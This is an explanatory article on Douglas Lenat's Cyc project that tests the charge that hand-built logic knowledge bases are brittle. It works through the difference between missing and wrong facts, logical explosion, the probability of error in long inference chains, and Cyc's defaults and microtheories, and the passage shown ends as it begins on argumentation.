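# Cyc and the charge that hand-built logic knowledge bases are brittle

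## What is Cyc, and what is the charge against it?

Cyc (pronounced "sike", from "encyclopedia") is an artificial intelligence project that the American computer scientist Douglas Lenat began in July 1984. Its aim is to give a computer common sense, meaning the everyday knowledge that people take for granted in one another and rarely write down. Lenat's team entered this knowledge by hand, one statement at a time, in a formal language that a program can reason over. The work started at the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation, a research consortium of American companies in Austin, Texas. In 1995 it moved to its own company, Cycorp, which Lenat led until he died in August 2023.

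A store of formal statements like this is called a knowledge base, and each statement is called an assertion. *CYC* (Lenat, 1995) gives some examples in English: nobody eats while asleep; you can usually see other people's noses but not their hearts; half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table. Nobody prints such facts, even in children's encyclopedias, and telling them to another adult would be slightly insulting.

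### A fact, a rule and an inference

An assertion can record a particular fact or a general rule. Here is a fact in CycL, Cyc's formal language:

`(#$isa #$BillClinton #$UnitedStatesPresident)`

In English: Bill Clinton is a United States president. The sign `#$` marks a term in Cyc's vocabulary, and `isa` means that the first thing belongs to the class named second. A simple rule looks like this:

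`(#$implies (#$isa ?X #$UnitedStatesPresident) (#$isa ?X #$Person))`

Take anything you like and call it X. If X is a United States president, then X is a person.

The inference engine is the program that combines assertions. To answer whether Bill Clinton is a person, it can look for a rule whose "then" part fits the question, replace X with Clinton, and search for an assertion that satisfies the "if" part. The fact above satisfies it, so the answer is yes, although that answer isn't written in either assertion. Harder questions take many such steps, each depending on earlier ones, in a sequence called an inference chain. Lenat explained in *Douglas Lenat*, an interview for the Lex Fridman Podcast, that predicate logic, the century-old formal language on which CycL builds, lets "a mechanical procedure" reach the same conclusions a person would draw from the same information.

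In its first years, the Cyc team used frames, which are records with labelled slots. The frame for coke, the fuel, had slots for properties such as color (gray) and hardness (high). Frames were awkward for a sentence like "Austin is between Dallas and San Antonio", which relates three things, and worse for sentences about what one party believes another party wants. Lenat wrote that the team therefore moved to first-order predicate calculus with extensions. So the project made its original argument about brittleness before it adopted the logic that critics now blame for brittleness.

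### The problem Cyc was meant to solve

In the early 1980s, AI's commercial hopes rested on expert systems, programs that hold a specialist's knowledge of a narrow field, usually as if-then rules. One of the best known was MYCIN, which advised physicians on bacterial infections of the blood and on meningitis. In the lecture *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, John McCarthy (1984), one of the founders of AI, reported that MYCIN, when used as intended, scored better than medical students, interns and practicing physicians, and about as well as experts in bacterial disease. But if it was told that a patient had cholera bacteria in his intestines, it would recommend two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely have died of cholera long before then because his diarrhea had not been treated.

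MYCIN's rules dealt with bacteria, symptoms, tests and antibiotics, but not with illness or death. McCarthy called such programs "brittle", by which he meant that they are hard to extend beyond the scope their designers had in mind and usually give no sign when a case falls outside it.

Lenat made the same point about MYCIN in *Artificial Intelligence as Common Sense Knowledge*, a talk from the project's early years. He said that MYCIN only decides which of five kinds of meningitis you are most likely to have, and that if asked to help with a broken bicycle, it will name a kind of meningitis.

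Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) announced Cyc in *CYC*, which quoted McCarthy's definition and promised in its subtitle to overcome brittleness. The paper started from how people cope with the unexpected. When a doctor's specialist knowledge fails, she falls back on more general knowledge, and if that fails too, on an analogy with some distant field, such as thinking of an infection as an invading army. In *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, Lenat later turned this into a formal hypothesis about what intelligent behavior in unexpected situations requires. An expert system has no such knowledge to fall back on, and Cyc was meant to supply it.

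In their example, a medical program contains this rule: if the doctor asks the patient "Do you have X?" and the patient says yes, then the patient has X. The rule works in many cases, but it can lead to a wrong diagnosis when X is something people lie about, such as insanity in the family. The builders trace the error to the rule and add an exception, and later they add another. The program can't infer anything from a label like "asked in interview", which the authors remarked might as well be "F083", so the builders have to think of every exception themselves.

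With Cyc, the person entering the rule would also have to say what its terms mean, by attaching them to concepts already in the knowledge base. Asking in an interview is a kind of querying, which is a kind of two-way communication and also draws on memory. Cyc already holds conditions for communication and memory to succeed: the listener has to understand the speaker, the speaker has to want to communicate, and the memory has to be accurate. Negating these conditions produces a list of ways the medical rule can fail: the patient misunderstood the question, did not want to tell the truth, or remembered wrongly, or the doctor misunderstood the reply. The paper lists six, and no medical expert had to think of any of them. The example illustrated the design on a small piece of the knowledge base, and there was no large system to test yet.

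Lenat argued that all this had to be written by hand because the alternatives needed the same knowledge before they could start. In "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence", "they" means the police, but if "feared" is changed to "advocated", "they" means the demonstrators. The grammar is identical, so only somebody who knows about police and demonstrators can tell. A program has to understand sentences like these to learn by reading. Lenat planned to start with about a million hand-written assertions, after which, from the mid-1990s, the system would gather more through reading and machine learning.

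The Cyc team worked from a one-volume desk encyclopedia. They wanted the text of each article, and they also wrote down what its author had assumed the reader knew. McCarthy had brought one example to their attention: "Napoleon died on St. Helena. Wellington was saddened." Any reader can tell that Wellington outlived Napoleon. For a program to infer this, someone has to enter that people react only to events they are conscious of, and that they must be alive to be conscious of anything.

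### Size and cost

Lenat and colleagues planned to encode about 400 articles themselves, each of a different type. Between 10 and 50 less specialized staff would then add the other 30,000 or so, mostly by copying and editing similar entries. Assuming each person encoded a paragraph a day, Lenat's group estimated that the staff's share would take about 150 person-years, but gave no estimate in money. In his later talk, Lenat put the total for the whole decade at 250 person-years.

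The figures for the years after that come from Lenat's own articles, a 2002 profile in Stanford Magazine, WIRED's *One Genius' Lonely Crusade to Teach a Computer Common Sense* (2016), and the critic Yuxi Liu's essay *Cyc* (2025), an obituary for the project.

| Date | Assertions or rules | Effort and money | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 (plan) | 30,000 encyclopedia articles, plus the common sense behind them | about 150 person-years for the entry staff | Lenat and colleagues |
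| 1995 | about 1 million entered by hand | about 100 person-years | Lenat |
| 2002 | no figure | 600 person-years, $60 million | Stanford Magazine |
| 2016 | 15 million | no figure | WIRED |
| 2025 | 30 million | 2,000 person-years, $200 million | Liu |

The assertion counts deserve some caution, and Lenat himself called the exact number a red herring. Cyc covered about a thousand occupations in 1995. A single assertion stated that two professions are more or less separate unless one is a specialization of the other, which made a million assertions like "Surgeons are rarely masons" unnecessary. A better-designed knowledge base can therefore be smaller. Labor is easier to compare, and Liu's total is about thirteen times the 1985 estimate for the entry staff. His dollar figure works out to somewhat under $7 per rule.

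Goldman Sachs used Cyc to monitor its computer systems, according to WIRED, and the Cleveland Clinic worked on a version that selects patients for clinical studies and explains each choice, as MIT Technology Review described in *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016). Liu nonetheless concludes that Cyc never reached intellectual maturity. Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues, 32 researchers in all, write in *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* (2025) that the goal of a comprehensive, multi-purpose knowledge resource like the one Cyc set out to build persists. If the method itself causes brittleness, a successor built the same way would also be brittle.

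### The charge

In September 2023, after Lenat's death, programmers and former colleagues shared memories of him in an online discussion. One of them had joined Cycorp as a summer intern at 17, and spent the first summer entering facts like "A cat has four legs" in formal logic and the second programming. The former intern wrote of Lenat with gratitude and admiration, but had become convinced, for two reasons, that the technical approach was not working.

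The plainest form of the brittleness charge comes from a comment that Cyc's reasoning did not feel human because formal logic is a poor model of human thought. If any fact is even slightly off, the chain of reasoning fails and the system can do nothing. People given slightly wrong information do only slightly worse, which engineers call graceful degradation.

The other reason was that the former intern believed Cyc's performance, measured by something like SAT scores, would plateau well below human level as more time and money were spent on it. The comment adds that large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots, give the opposite result on both counts.

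This is one person's recollection and should be weighed as such. The comment gives no test scores and no example of a query that failed because of a wrong fact, and the writer only imagined drawing the curve. Still, the writer had typed assertions into Cyc and watched it work on real problems, and so had seen more than most critics. Stanford Magazine noted in 2002 that skeptics persisted partly because few of them had seen Cyc in action. Two other insiders in the same discussion remembered Cyc differently, and neither complained that chains of reasoning failed because of a slightly wrong fact. One, a programmer who had helped write the early system in the 1980s, left unhappy with some of the arbitrariness in the knowledge base but came to value the project again years later. The other, an employee from the early 2000s, expected the field to return to logic once progress in language models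 slowed.

The two reasons are also distinct, because a flattening curve could come from brittle reasoning but could just as well come from a knowledge base that was still too small or an inference engine too slow to use the knowledge it had.

### Missing knowledge and wrong knowledge

Between 1985 and 2023 the word "brittle" changed its meaning. McCarthy and Lenat used it for a coverage failure, in which the knowledge a program needs was never entered. MYCIN's information about tetracycline and cholera bacteria was true enough, but the program failed because nobody had entered what cholera does to a patient. The method in the 1985 paper assumed this kind of failure. After encoding an article, the team would ask Cyc questions, and a wrong answer "points out a lack" of some common sense fact or some method of reasoning. "In either case, add it." This step does not deal with false assertions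 already in the knowledge base.

The former intern's complaint is about that case. Napoleon and Wellington can show the difference between a missing assertion and a wrong one. Suppose nobody has told Cyc that a person must be alive to hear news. Cyc then can't use Wellington's sadness to work out which man outlived the other, but adding that assertion repairs the gap. Now suppose the assertion is in place, but somebody has entered the year of Napoleon's death as 1861 instead of 1821. Wellington died in 1852, so the dates imply that Napoleon outlived him, while Wellington's sadness implies the opposite. Adding more common-sense assertions won't correct the date.

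Lenat's cure, growth, therefore affects the two faults differently. Each true assertion added makes a coverage failure slightly less likely, but any assertion added may be wrong. A larger knowledge base also gives a wrong fact more chances to conflict with something, and a conflict is at least a warning. By 1995 Lenat had a prototype that used Cyc to look for such conflicts in other people's data, searching personnel tables for oddities such as employees hired before they were born.

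The distinction between missing and wrong knowledge is less clear for general rules. "If the patient says yes, the patient has X" is false as it stands because it lacks an exception. The same goes for the rule about noses and hearts, since a surgeon can see the heart during a heart operation. Cyc's builders expected this and treated most assertions as true only by default and only within a stated context. The mistyped date is a harder case for them because it is an error that adding an exception wouldn't fix. It is also closer to what the former intern meant by a fact that is slightly off.

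A missing premise and a false premise can look the same to a user, who asks a question and gets a silly answer or none. A poor test score therefore can't settle which kind of brittleness Cyc suffered from unless someone traces the failed chain of reasoning back to see which fault caused it.

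## How can one wrong fact defeat a logical inference?

In the Cognitive World column *Sometimes the Veneer of Intelligence is Not Enough* (2017), Lenat describes asking Google how tall the President of the United States was when Donald Trump was born. He got 37 million hits. None that he looked at held the answer, though almost all of them gave Trump's date of birth, June 14, 1946. So he asked who was president on that date, found that it was Harry S. Truman, and then asked for Truman's height.

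Lenat argued that people do this kind of splitting without noticing, and that Cyc could do it too. Google's search bar had 70 billion pieces of knowledge and Cyc only 15 million, but Cyc could combine its pieces, a few steps deep. The steps eventually "bottom out" in specific facts, such as a birth date, which Cyc could look up elsewhere. Any of those facts may be wrong, and the short question about the president's height shows what happens when one is.

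### The facts, the rules and the chain

The answer needs three facts. In a simplified version of CycL, with made-up names, they look like this:

`(#$birthDate #$DonaldTrump 1946-06-14)`

`(#$presidentFromTo #$HarryTruman 1945-04-12 1953-01-20)`

`(#$height #$HarryTruman 5ft9in)`

The first word in each line is a predicate, the name of a property or relation. Two rules connect the facts:

- **Rule 1.** If X was born on date D, and Y became president before D and left office after D, then Y was president when X was born.
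- **Rule 2.** If Y was president when X was born, and Y's height is H, then the president was H tall when X was born.

The engine takes Trump's birth date from the first fact and looks for a term of office that includes it. Truman's does, so by Rule 1 Truman was president when Trump was born. The third fact gives Truman's height, and Rule 2 then gives the answer, 5 feet 9 inches. The inference uses five premises (three facts and two rules) and a comparison of dates.

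Even in this small example, one of the rules is only roughly true. Rule 2 assumes that a person's recorded height was also their height on the day in question. That is good enough for Truman, who was 62, but the same rule would conclude that Trump, who was a newborn, was 6 feet 3 inches tall.

The dates are easy to check against the Truman Library's *Daily Appointments of Harry S. Truman*, which covers April 12, 1945 to January 20, 1953. Truman took the oath two hours after hearing that Franklin D. Roosevelt had died, according to the U.S. Senate's *Swearing In of Harry S. Truman*.

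The height in Lenat's column is most likely three inches too low. Lenat reported that Google gave it as 5 feet 6 inches, "millions of times over". But an archived White House page for children lists 5 feet 9 inches, and Fold3, a website of military records, lists 69, presumably in inches, which is the same height. Neither is an ideal authority, and the White House page credits its information to fifth-graders at an elementary school in Arlington, Virginia. But they agree with each other and with the usual lists of presidents' heights.

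His own example therefore probably contains a wrong fact. Every step of the inference still goes through, and the answer is three inches off because the premise was three inches off. The error stays that small because the height passes straight from the third fact into the answer, and no other step depends on it. The birth date plays a different role in the chain, and errors in it have different effects.

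### A true fact that nothing matches

Suppose that whoever entered Trump's birth date used a predicate called `dateOfBirth`, while Rule 1 uses `birthDate`. An English reader can tell that the two names mean the same thing, but the inference engine compares symbols, and these differ, so nothing satisfies the "if" part of Rule 1. The chain stops at the first step and the user gets no answer. The same happens if the predicate is right but the date is stored as text, "June 14, 1946", and the engine can only compare dates written as numbers.

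This comes closest to what the former intern described, a chain that fails outright over something trivial. It is a coverage failure, because the knowledge base lacks an assertion that the two predicates mean the same thing, but none of its existing assertions is false. Once somebody adds the missing assertion, the chain works again, along with every other chain that had stopped for the same reason.

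A missing fact can also lead to a wrong answer. Many databases and logic programs treat whatever they can't prove as false. If such a program can't prove that the United States had a president when Trump was born, it will answer that there wasn't one.

### A false date

If the predicate is right but someone types the year as 1945 instead of 1946, the engine still gives the correct height, even though one of its premises is false. Truman had been president for two months on June 14, 1945, so the engine finds the same term of office.

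How much harm a wrong fact does depends on the question as well as the size of the error. In the example, Trump's recorded birth date could be more than a year too early, or six and a half years too late, and the inference would still lead to Truman, because the date only has to fall within Truman's presidency. If the question were about Trump's age, a birth date one year off would make the answer one year off.

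If the typist enters 1944 instead of 1946, the recorded date is June 14, 1944. The engine matches that date to Roosevelt's term, looks up his height and answers 6 feet 2 inches. Of the nine years that differ from 1946 only in the last digit, four (1945, 1947, 1948 and 1949) don't change the answer, and the other five make the engine return Roosevelt's height.

Logicians call an argument valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are, and sound if its premises are true as well. The argument for Roosevelt is valid but unsound, because one of its premises is false. An inference engine guarantees only validity, so it presents Roosevelt's height exactly as it would present Truman's. A user who asks to see the proof could notice that the birth year 1944 is wrong, but only if he already knows roughly when Trump was born.

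The phrase "slightly off" can therefore mislead. Two years is a small error in a date of birth, and the resulting height is only five inches too tall. But the system has picked the wrong president, so anything else it infers about him (his party, his wife, the wars he fought) will be about the wrong man too. The damage doesn't grow gradually with the error in the date, because the answer changes only when the date crosses April 12, 1945.

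### Two dates at once

The typist's error replaced the correct date. Suppose instead that the knowledge base holds both dates, June 14, 1946 from one source and June 14, 1944 from another. Holding both isn't a contradiction on its own. The engine finds two proofs and returns two heights, and a sensible user will conclude that something is wrong.

The contradiction appears once the knowledge base also contains a rule that a person has only one date of birth, as any decent common-sense knowledge base would. The engine can then infer from the 1946 date that Trump was not born on June 14, 1944, which contradicts the other assertion.

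True facts can also produce a contradiction. Roosevelt was president on April 12, 1945, until he died, and Truman became president that evening. Suppose the knowledge base records terms of office by date only, and somebody has loosened Rule 1 to include the first and last day of a term. It then follows that both men were president when somebody born that day was born. Adding a rule that the country has one president at a time creates a contradiction. If Rule 1 stays as it is, with "before" and "after", the same person was born under no president. Recording the hour would solve the problem, but it would require looking up the hour for everybody.

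### From a contradiction to anything

In classical logic, the standard textbook system, every statement follows from a contradiction about Trump's birthday, including statements unrelated to his birthday. Logicians call this explosion, and the derivation is short. Let P be "Trump was born on June 14, 1944" and let Q be any statement, such as "Truman was nine feet tall".

1. **P.** The knowledge base contains this assertion.
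2. **Not-P.** This follows from the 1946 date and the rule that people have one date of birth.
3. **P or Q.** This follows from line 1, because an "or" statement is true if at least one of its parts is true.
4. **Q.** This follows from lines 2 and 3. At least one of P and Q is true, and it isn't P.

So Truman was nine feet tall. Replace Q with "Truman was not nine feet tall" and the same four lines prove that too.

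People use both rules of inference in this argument all the time. Line 4 is the reasoning you use when you know your keys are in the coat or in the car, find they aren't in the coat, and conclude that they must be in the car. Line 3 looks odd only because someone who knows that P is true has little reason to say "P or Q". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* (1996) credits William of Soissons with discovering the argument in the twelfth century.

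We can also see this without choosing particular rules. A conclusion follows from some premises if there is no possible situation in which all the premises are true and the conclusion is false. When the premises contradict each other, there is no possible situation in which they are all true, so there is none in which they are all true and Truman is under nine feet tall. Every other conclusion meets the condition in the same empty way.

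The philosopher Jack Copeland applied this to Cyc in *CYC: A Case Study in Ontological Engineering* (1997). According to Lenat and his colleague R. V. Guha, Cyc's general inference mechanism was guaranteed to find a classically valid inference only when the premises and conclusion were all Horn clauses. A Horn clause is an "or" statement in which at most one part lacks a "not". Most if-then rules have this form, since "if A and B, then C" is equivalent to "not-A, or not-B, or C".

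Copeland showed that Q can still be derived under this restriction. The restriction excludes "P or Q", which has two parts without a "not" and so isn't a Horn clause. But "not-P or Q" is a Horn clause, and it follows from not-P. It amounts to the rule "if P, then Q", which in this example is "if Trump was born in 1944, then Truman was nine feet tall". Since the knowledge base also contains P, Q follows. In Copeland's notation the proof takes three steps, and a proof of that length exists for every statement the knowledge base can express.

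Such proofs can exist without a program finding them. The engine in the example of Clinton the president works backward from the question through its rules. Nobody has entered a rule that ends in "Truman was nine feet tall", and the engine won't create one. Other programs prove a statement by assuming its opposite and searching for a contradiction. If the knowledge base already holds two birth dates for Trump, such a program may find that contradiction and count it as a proof, whatever the question was. Copeland argues from the guarantee about Horn clauses that a mechanism that finds every valid inference of a certain form will also find the absurd ones. He gives no example of Cyc doing so.

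Copeland's warning is still serious. Within the affected part, he writes, "the KB will answer Yes to anything", and this may do a lot of damage before somebody notices, for example in a missile system. Lenat and the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum had expected contradictions and thought a large knowledge base could live with them, because its parts would stand on separate supports, like buttes in a desert. Copeland replied that Cyc was a single integrated whole, in which any part could use what another had inferred.

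Some logicians have dropped the rule that causes the trouble. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the Cologne School of the late fifteenth century rejected the step from "P or Q" and "not-P" to Q. Modern logics in which a contradiction does not imply everything are called paraconsistent. *Relevance Logic in Computer Science* traces the idea of using one in AI reasoning programs to a 1976 proposal by Shapiro and Wand.

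Copeland objects that principles of logic "come away in clusters". A logic without explosion typically also lacks either the step that found the keys or the principle that if A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C. Losing either would seriously hamper a common-sense reasoner. But the choice is less severe for an engineer than for a logician, because a program can keep all the rules of classical logic and restrict which assertions it may combine. Cyc's builders did roughly this when they divided the knowledge base into contexts.

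### The arithmetic of long chains

The question about the president's height has five premises. Harder questions may need hundreds, and then even a low rate of error matters. Suppose each premise is right with probability *p*, independently of the others. The probability that all *n* premises of a chain are right is *p* multiplied by itself *n* times:

*P*(all right) = *p*ⁿ

| Each premise is right | 5 premises | 20 premises | 100 premises | 1,000 premises |
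|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% of the time | 77% | 36% | 0.6% | practically 0 |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.95% | 99.8% | 99% | 90% |

If 99 percent of the assertions in a knowledge base are right, a chain of five premises is free of error 95 percent of the time. At 69 premises the odds are about even, and at 100 they fall to 37 percent. For a chain of 1,000 premises to be free of error nine times in ten, no more than about one assertion in 9,500 can be wrong, and people entering facts by hand would find it hard to be that accurate.

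These figures slightly understate the chance of a correct answer, because a chain with a false premise can still reach a true conclusion, as it did when Trump's birth year became 1945. The formula gives the chance that the whole proof is sound. The chance of a correct answer is at least that high and may well be higher.

The formula also depends on the length of the chain, not on the size of the knowledge base. If 1 percent of Cyc's 15 million assertions were wrong, it would contain 150,000 wrong ones, but a typical five-premise question would still avoid all of them 95 percent of the time. Lenat spoke of reasoning a few steps deep, which suggests that he had chains like this in mind. For the former intern's complaint to apply to them, the error rate would have to be much higher, or each step would have to use a great many premises.

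A single contradiction anywhere the engine can reach is enough for explosion, so the size of the knowledge base matters a great deal. Even if only one assertion in ten million were wrong, a knowledge base of 15 million assertions would have only a 22 percent chance of containing no errors. The chance of consistency is higher than that, because a wrong assertion produces a contradiction only if it conflicts with something else. Still, nobody should expect a hand-built knowledge base of this size to be consistent throughout, and Lenat and Feigenbaum did not expect it.

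Cyc's designers proposed to prefer the shorter of two conflicting inferences. Copeland objected that a short inference is in general no more likely to have a true conclusion than a long one, and gave the example of a two-step proof, from a contradiction, that the world ended ten minutes ago. The example is correct, but it is a special case because its two premises contradict each other. They cannot both be true, so formulas that treat premises as independent don't apply. Among chains whose premises are equally reliable and independent, the one with fewer premises is more likely to be sound. Where premises differ in reliability, length is a poor guide, since one dubious rule can add more risk of error than twenty well-checked dates.

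### Several routes to the same answer

A person who has forgotten when Truman took office can often work out who was president in 1946 from other facts. A knowledge base can do the same if it contains enough overlapping knowledge, which makes one wrong or missing fact much less likely to defeat an inference.

If each premise is right 95 percent of the time, a chain of 20 premises is free of error with a probability of only 0.36. If three such chains lead to the same conclusion and share no premises, all three contain an error with probability 0.64 × 0.64 × 0.64, or about 0.26, so at least one is free of error with probability 0.74. With ten chains, that probability rises to almost 0.99.

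This requires the chains to be independent, which is harder to arrange than it looks. The Truman Library's calendar entry for June 14, 1946 would show who was president that day without relying on the dates of Truman's term. That protects against an error in those dates, but not against an error in Trump's birth date, which the engine needs to pick the entry. If 10 of each chain's 20 premises are common to all three chains, the chance that at least one chain is sound falls from 0.74 to 0.56.

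One can also do without the birth date. Trump was 70 when he first took office on January 20, 2017, so he must have been born between January 21, 1946 and January 20, 1947, and Truman was president for that whole period. But somebody most likely calculated Trump's age by subtracting his date of birth from the date of the inauguration, so this is probably not a separate line of evidence. If that date of birth is wrong, the age is wrong too, and both chains of inference fail.

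Truman's height shows the same problem on a larger scale. Lenat found the figure 5 feet 6 inches millions of times, but if all those pages copied one another, they count as only one piece of evidence. The White House page and Fold3 may also have taken their figures from the same place. Evidence inside a knowledge base can lack independence too, for instance when one person misunderstands a predicate and enters a thousand facts with it, or when every chain of inference uses the same faulty rule.

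Even when at least one of three chains is sound, it may not be clear which one. If an error merely stops a chain, as the misnamed predicate did, the engine can take the answer from whichever chain still works, and the figure of 0.74 applies. If an error produces a wrong answer, the chains disagree and the engine has to choose between them. A majority vote is then less reliable than a single chain, because the probability that at least two of the three are sound is only 0.29, compared with 0.36 for one. Voting works much better when the chains are short. With five premises each and the same rate of error, one chain is sound with probability 0.77 and at least two out of three with probability 0.87.

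Disagreement between chains of inference is a useful warning, but it also produces a contradiction when a rule allows only one answer. A knowledge base with many overlapping chains will catch more of its errors than a sparse one, but it will also need a way to reason sensibly while those errors remain.

### Does the whole system stop?

An error in a knowledge base harms only the proofs that depend on it, contrary to the former intern's claim that a system with a slightly wrong fact in it can't do anything. If somebody replaces Trump's true birth date with the false date of June 14, 1944, the system can still answer how many legs a cat has or whether Wellington outlived Napoleon, because the proofs of those answers don't use the date. In classical logic, adding an assertion also never takes away a proof that was already available. If somebody adds the false date and leaves the true one in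 place, the engine can still prove that the president when Trump was born was 5 feet 9 inches tall.

The exception is a system that contains a contradiction and applies classical logic to it without restriction. A single wrong fact can then make the whole system useless, because the contradiction lets it prove any statement, true or false. "Can't do anything" is therefore a poor description of the failure. Whether Cyc was ever in that position depends on how well its contexts and its weighing of arguments kept contradictory statements apart.

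For a single question, the charge of brittleness is fair whenever the only available proof depends on the wrong fact. If a proof needs five premises and one is missing, it fails even when the other four are correct. The engine then returns nothing unless it has another route to the answer or can give a partial one, as systems that attach weights to their rules try to do.

But a wrong answer is often worse than no answer. When Google failed to answer Lenat's question, he knew it had failed, and he found what he wanted three queries later. If a knowledge base has the wrong birth date, someone who asks it the same question gets Roosevelt's height, 6 feet 2 inches, with a logically valid proof, and has no reason to ask again.

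## What does Cyc do to contain a wrong fact or a contradiction?

Cyc's builders expected errors like the one mistyped digit that replaced Truman's height with Roosevelt's, and they gave the system several ways to limit the damage. Cycorp's *Technology Overview* lists inconsistency among the obstacles that stalled early expert systems: once such a program "deduced False, bad things happened".

The company wrote that document for prospective customers, so it is good evidence of how the engineers meant Cyc to work but weak evidence of how well it worked. Lenat and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus gave another account of the design in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (2023). It needs the same caution because Lenat was describing his own system.

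### Defaults

Almost every common-sense rule has exceptions. Lenat and Marcus mention the rule that each person has a biological mother who is older than they are. Even that rule must have failed at some point, or infinitely many people would already have been born.

Classical logic has two truth values and CycL has five. An assertion can be monotonically true (true without exception), default true, undefined, default false or monotonically false. The word "monotonic" refers to a property of classical logic, in which adding an assertion never takes away a conclusion. With defaults, it can. Here are a rule and a fact, again in simplified CycL with made-up names:

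`(#$implies (#$isa ?X #$Bird) (#$canFly ?X))`

`(#$isa #$Pip #$Bird)`

The rule is only default true. Together the two assertions let Cyc infer that Pip can fly. Then somebody adds a third:

`(#$isa #$Pip #$Penguin)`

The exceptions to Cyc's rule that birds fly include penguins, cassowaries and birds with broken wings. Once someone tells Cyc that Pip is a penguin, the rule no longer applies to Pip, and the conclusion that Pip can fly disappears. Nobody has to correct or delete anything. In classical logic, a rule that all birds fly and a rule that no penguin flies would contradict each other as soon as the knowledge base included a penguin such as Pip.

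Defaults handle rules that are too general. "A cat has four legs", which the former intern typed in, can coexist with a record of a three-legged cat. Defaults help much less with a false fact about a particular thing, and sometimes they give it more influence. If somebody mistakenly records a sparrow as a penguin, the exception for penguins overrides the rule that birds fly, and Cyc wrongly concludes that the sparrow can't. Trump's mistyped birth date can also be default true, but that only means a better-supported date could override it if one were added.

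Defaults also weaken the guarantee that makes logic attractive. If nearly all the premises are true only most of the time, a valid proof can have a false conclusion even when nobody has made a mistake. Cycorp concedes this and advises that almost every application present several answers, with the reasons for and against each.

### Microtheories

In 1995, Lenat used two assertions to explain why Cyc needed contexts: you can usually see other people's noses, and you can't see anything in total darkness. Both are true, but each depends on an assumption about the light, and a program that ignores the assumption will find a contradiction.

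The team first tried to strip each assertion of its context and put everything into one common pool. According to the undated note *Microtheories*, Cyc already had a large number of assertions by the time the team added contexts. Cyc calls such a context a microtheory, a bundle of assertions that share assumptions. For example, a microtheory about normal physical conditions contains "Fluorine is a gas". The builders state once, for the whole bundle, that temperature and pressure are in the range usual on the Earth's surface.

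Cycorp requires the assertions within one microtheory to be consistent with one another, but allows them to contradict those in another. The two birth dates for Trump can therefore go into separate microtheories, one for each source:

`(#$ist #$SourceAMt (#$birthDate #$DonaldTrump 1946-06-14))`

`(#$ist #$SourceBMt (#$birthDate #$DonaldTrump 1944-06-14))`

The predicate `ist` means "is true in the context of". A question to Cyc also has a context, or microtheory, and the engine may use only the assertions in that microtheory and in the more general ones it inherits from. When a question is asked within Source A, the engine can't use the date from Source B, so the four-line proof that Truman was nine feet tall stops at its first line. Cyc can still ask the question in each context separately and report that one source implies Truman and the other Roosevelt. Cycorp describes the same arrangement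 for two experts who disagree.

Microtheories keep a contradiction from spreading but don't resolve it, and they do nothing about a false assertion that no other assertion contradicts. They can even hide a conflict that would have revealed an error. Suppose a microtheory of dates contains the wrong year for Napoleon's death, 1861, and a microtheory of biographies records that Wellington, who died in 1852, was saddened by the news. Cyc won't detect the conflict until a question draws on both microtheories, so the error may go unnoticed.

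Lenat and Marcus describe a tool that gives such a warning earlier, when an ontologist (Cycorp's word for a person who enters and organizes knowledge) adds an assertion. The tool shows any existing knowledge that appears to contradict the new assertion. They call this "usually a good thing", because it prompts the ontologist to work out the context in which each assertion holds, such as a range of years. Separate contexts are the right way to resolve a conflict between the king of Sweden in 1960 and the king today, but they would preserve an error such as a mistyped birth date.

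Inheritance also limits the protection. Suppose one assertion in a thousand is wrong and a microtheory holds 250 assertions of its own. The chance that all 250 are right is 78 percent. But if the microtheory inherits from 49 more general ones of the same size, a question asked in it can draw on 12,500 assertions, and the chance that all of them are right falls to about four in a million. The chance that they are consistent is higher, because most wrong assertions won't contradict anything. Still, a false assertion in a very general microtheory can be used in answering nearly every question.

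Cycorp also has to take the consistency it requires within a microtheory partly on trust. No program can check in every case whether a set of CycL assertions is free of contradictions, because the language is too expressive. The tool can find conflicts that take a few steps of inference to reach, but others may stay hidden until someone asks a question that exposes them.

### What the contexts cost

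In *Usability of upper level ontologies*, Conesa, Storey and Sugumaran (2010) found places where the hierarchy of microtheories was 50 levels deep in ResearchCyc, the version of Cyc that Cycorp licensed to researchers. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, asked in *Evaluating CYC* (2016) whether this depth was a feature, an unavoidable consequence of the design, or carelessness that should be cleaned up. He wanted outsiders to work with Cyc's team to evaluate it.

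Conesa and colleagues called working out how the microtheories fit together "difficult, manual, and error prone". One reason is that ResearchCyc lists every microtheory directly under BaseKB, the most general one, even when others lie in between. For example, the clothing microtheory falls under one for artifacts, which falls under one for artifact vocabulary, which falls under BaseKB. But the clothing microtheory also links directly to BaseKB, so a user who follows the direct links gets a misleading picture of the structure.

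They reported that choosing the right microtheory for an assertion could easily take several minutes, even for a trained ontologist who knew Cyc well. At three minutes each, a million assertions would take 50,000 hours, or about 25 person-years. Lenat estimated that Cyc's first million assertions took about 100 person-years in total, so this would add about a quarter. The actual time is probably lower, because an ontologist who has found the right microtheory can enter many related assertions there.

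Microtheories also make a new kind of error possible, because an ontologist can put a true assertion in the wrong one. "Fluorine is a gas" is false in a microtheory about conditions at −200 °C, where fluorine is a liquid. And if the assertion is in a microtheory that Cyc can't use for a particular question, Cyc answers as if nobody had entered it.

Some questions don't clearly belong to one microtheory. A naive theory of physics and a formal one cover many of the same objects and may disagree about them, so someone or something has to decide which applies. Brickley (2026) wrote on an ontology mailing list that a 1992 document on microtheories lacked a "particularly compelling answer" for conflicts between levels of abstraction, though he gave it credit for at least engaging with the problem.

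### Argumentation

Suppose both birth dates are visible from the context of the question. A program that accepts the first proof it finds will answer Truman or Roosevelt depending on where it looks first. Cyc's engine is supposed to find every argument it can for and against each answer, discard those that contradict themselves, and compare the rest, a process Cycorp calls argumentation.

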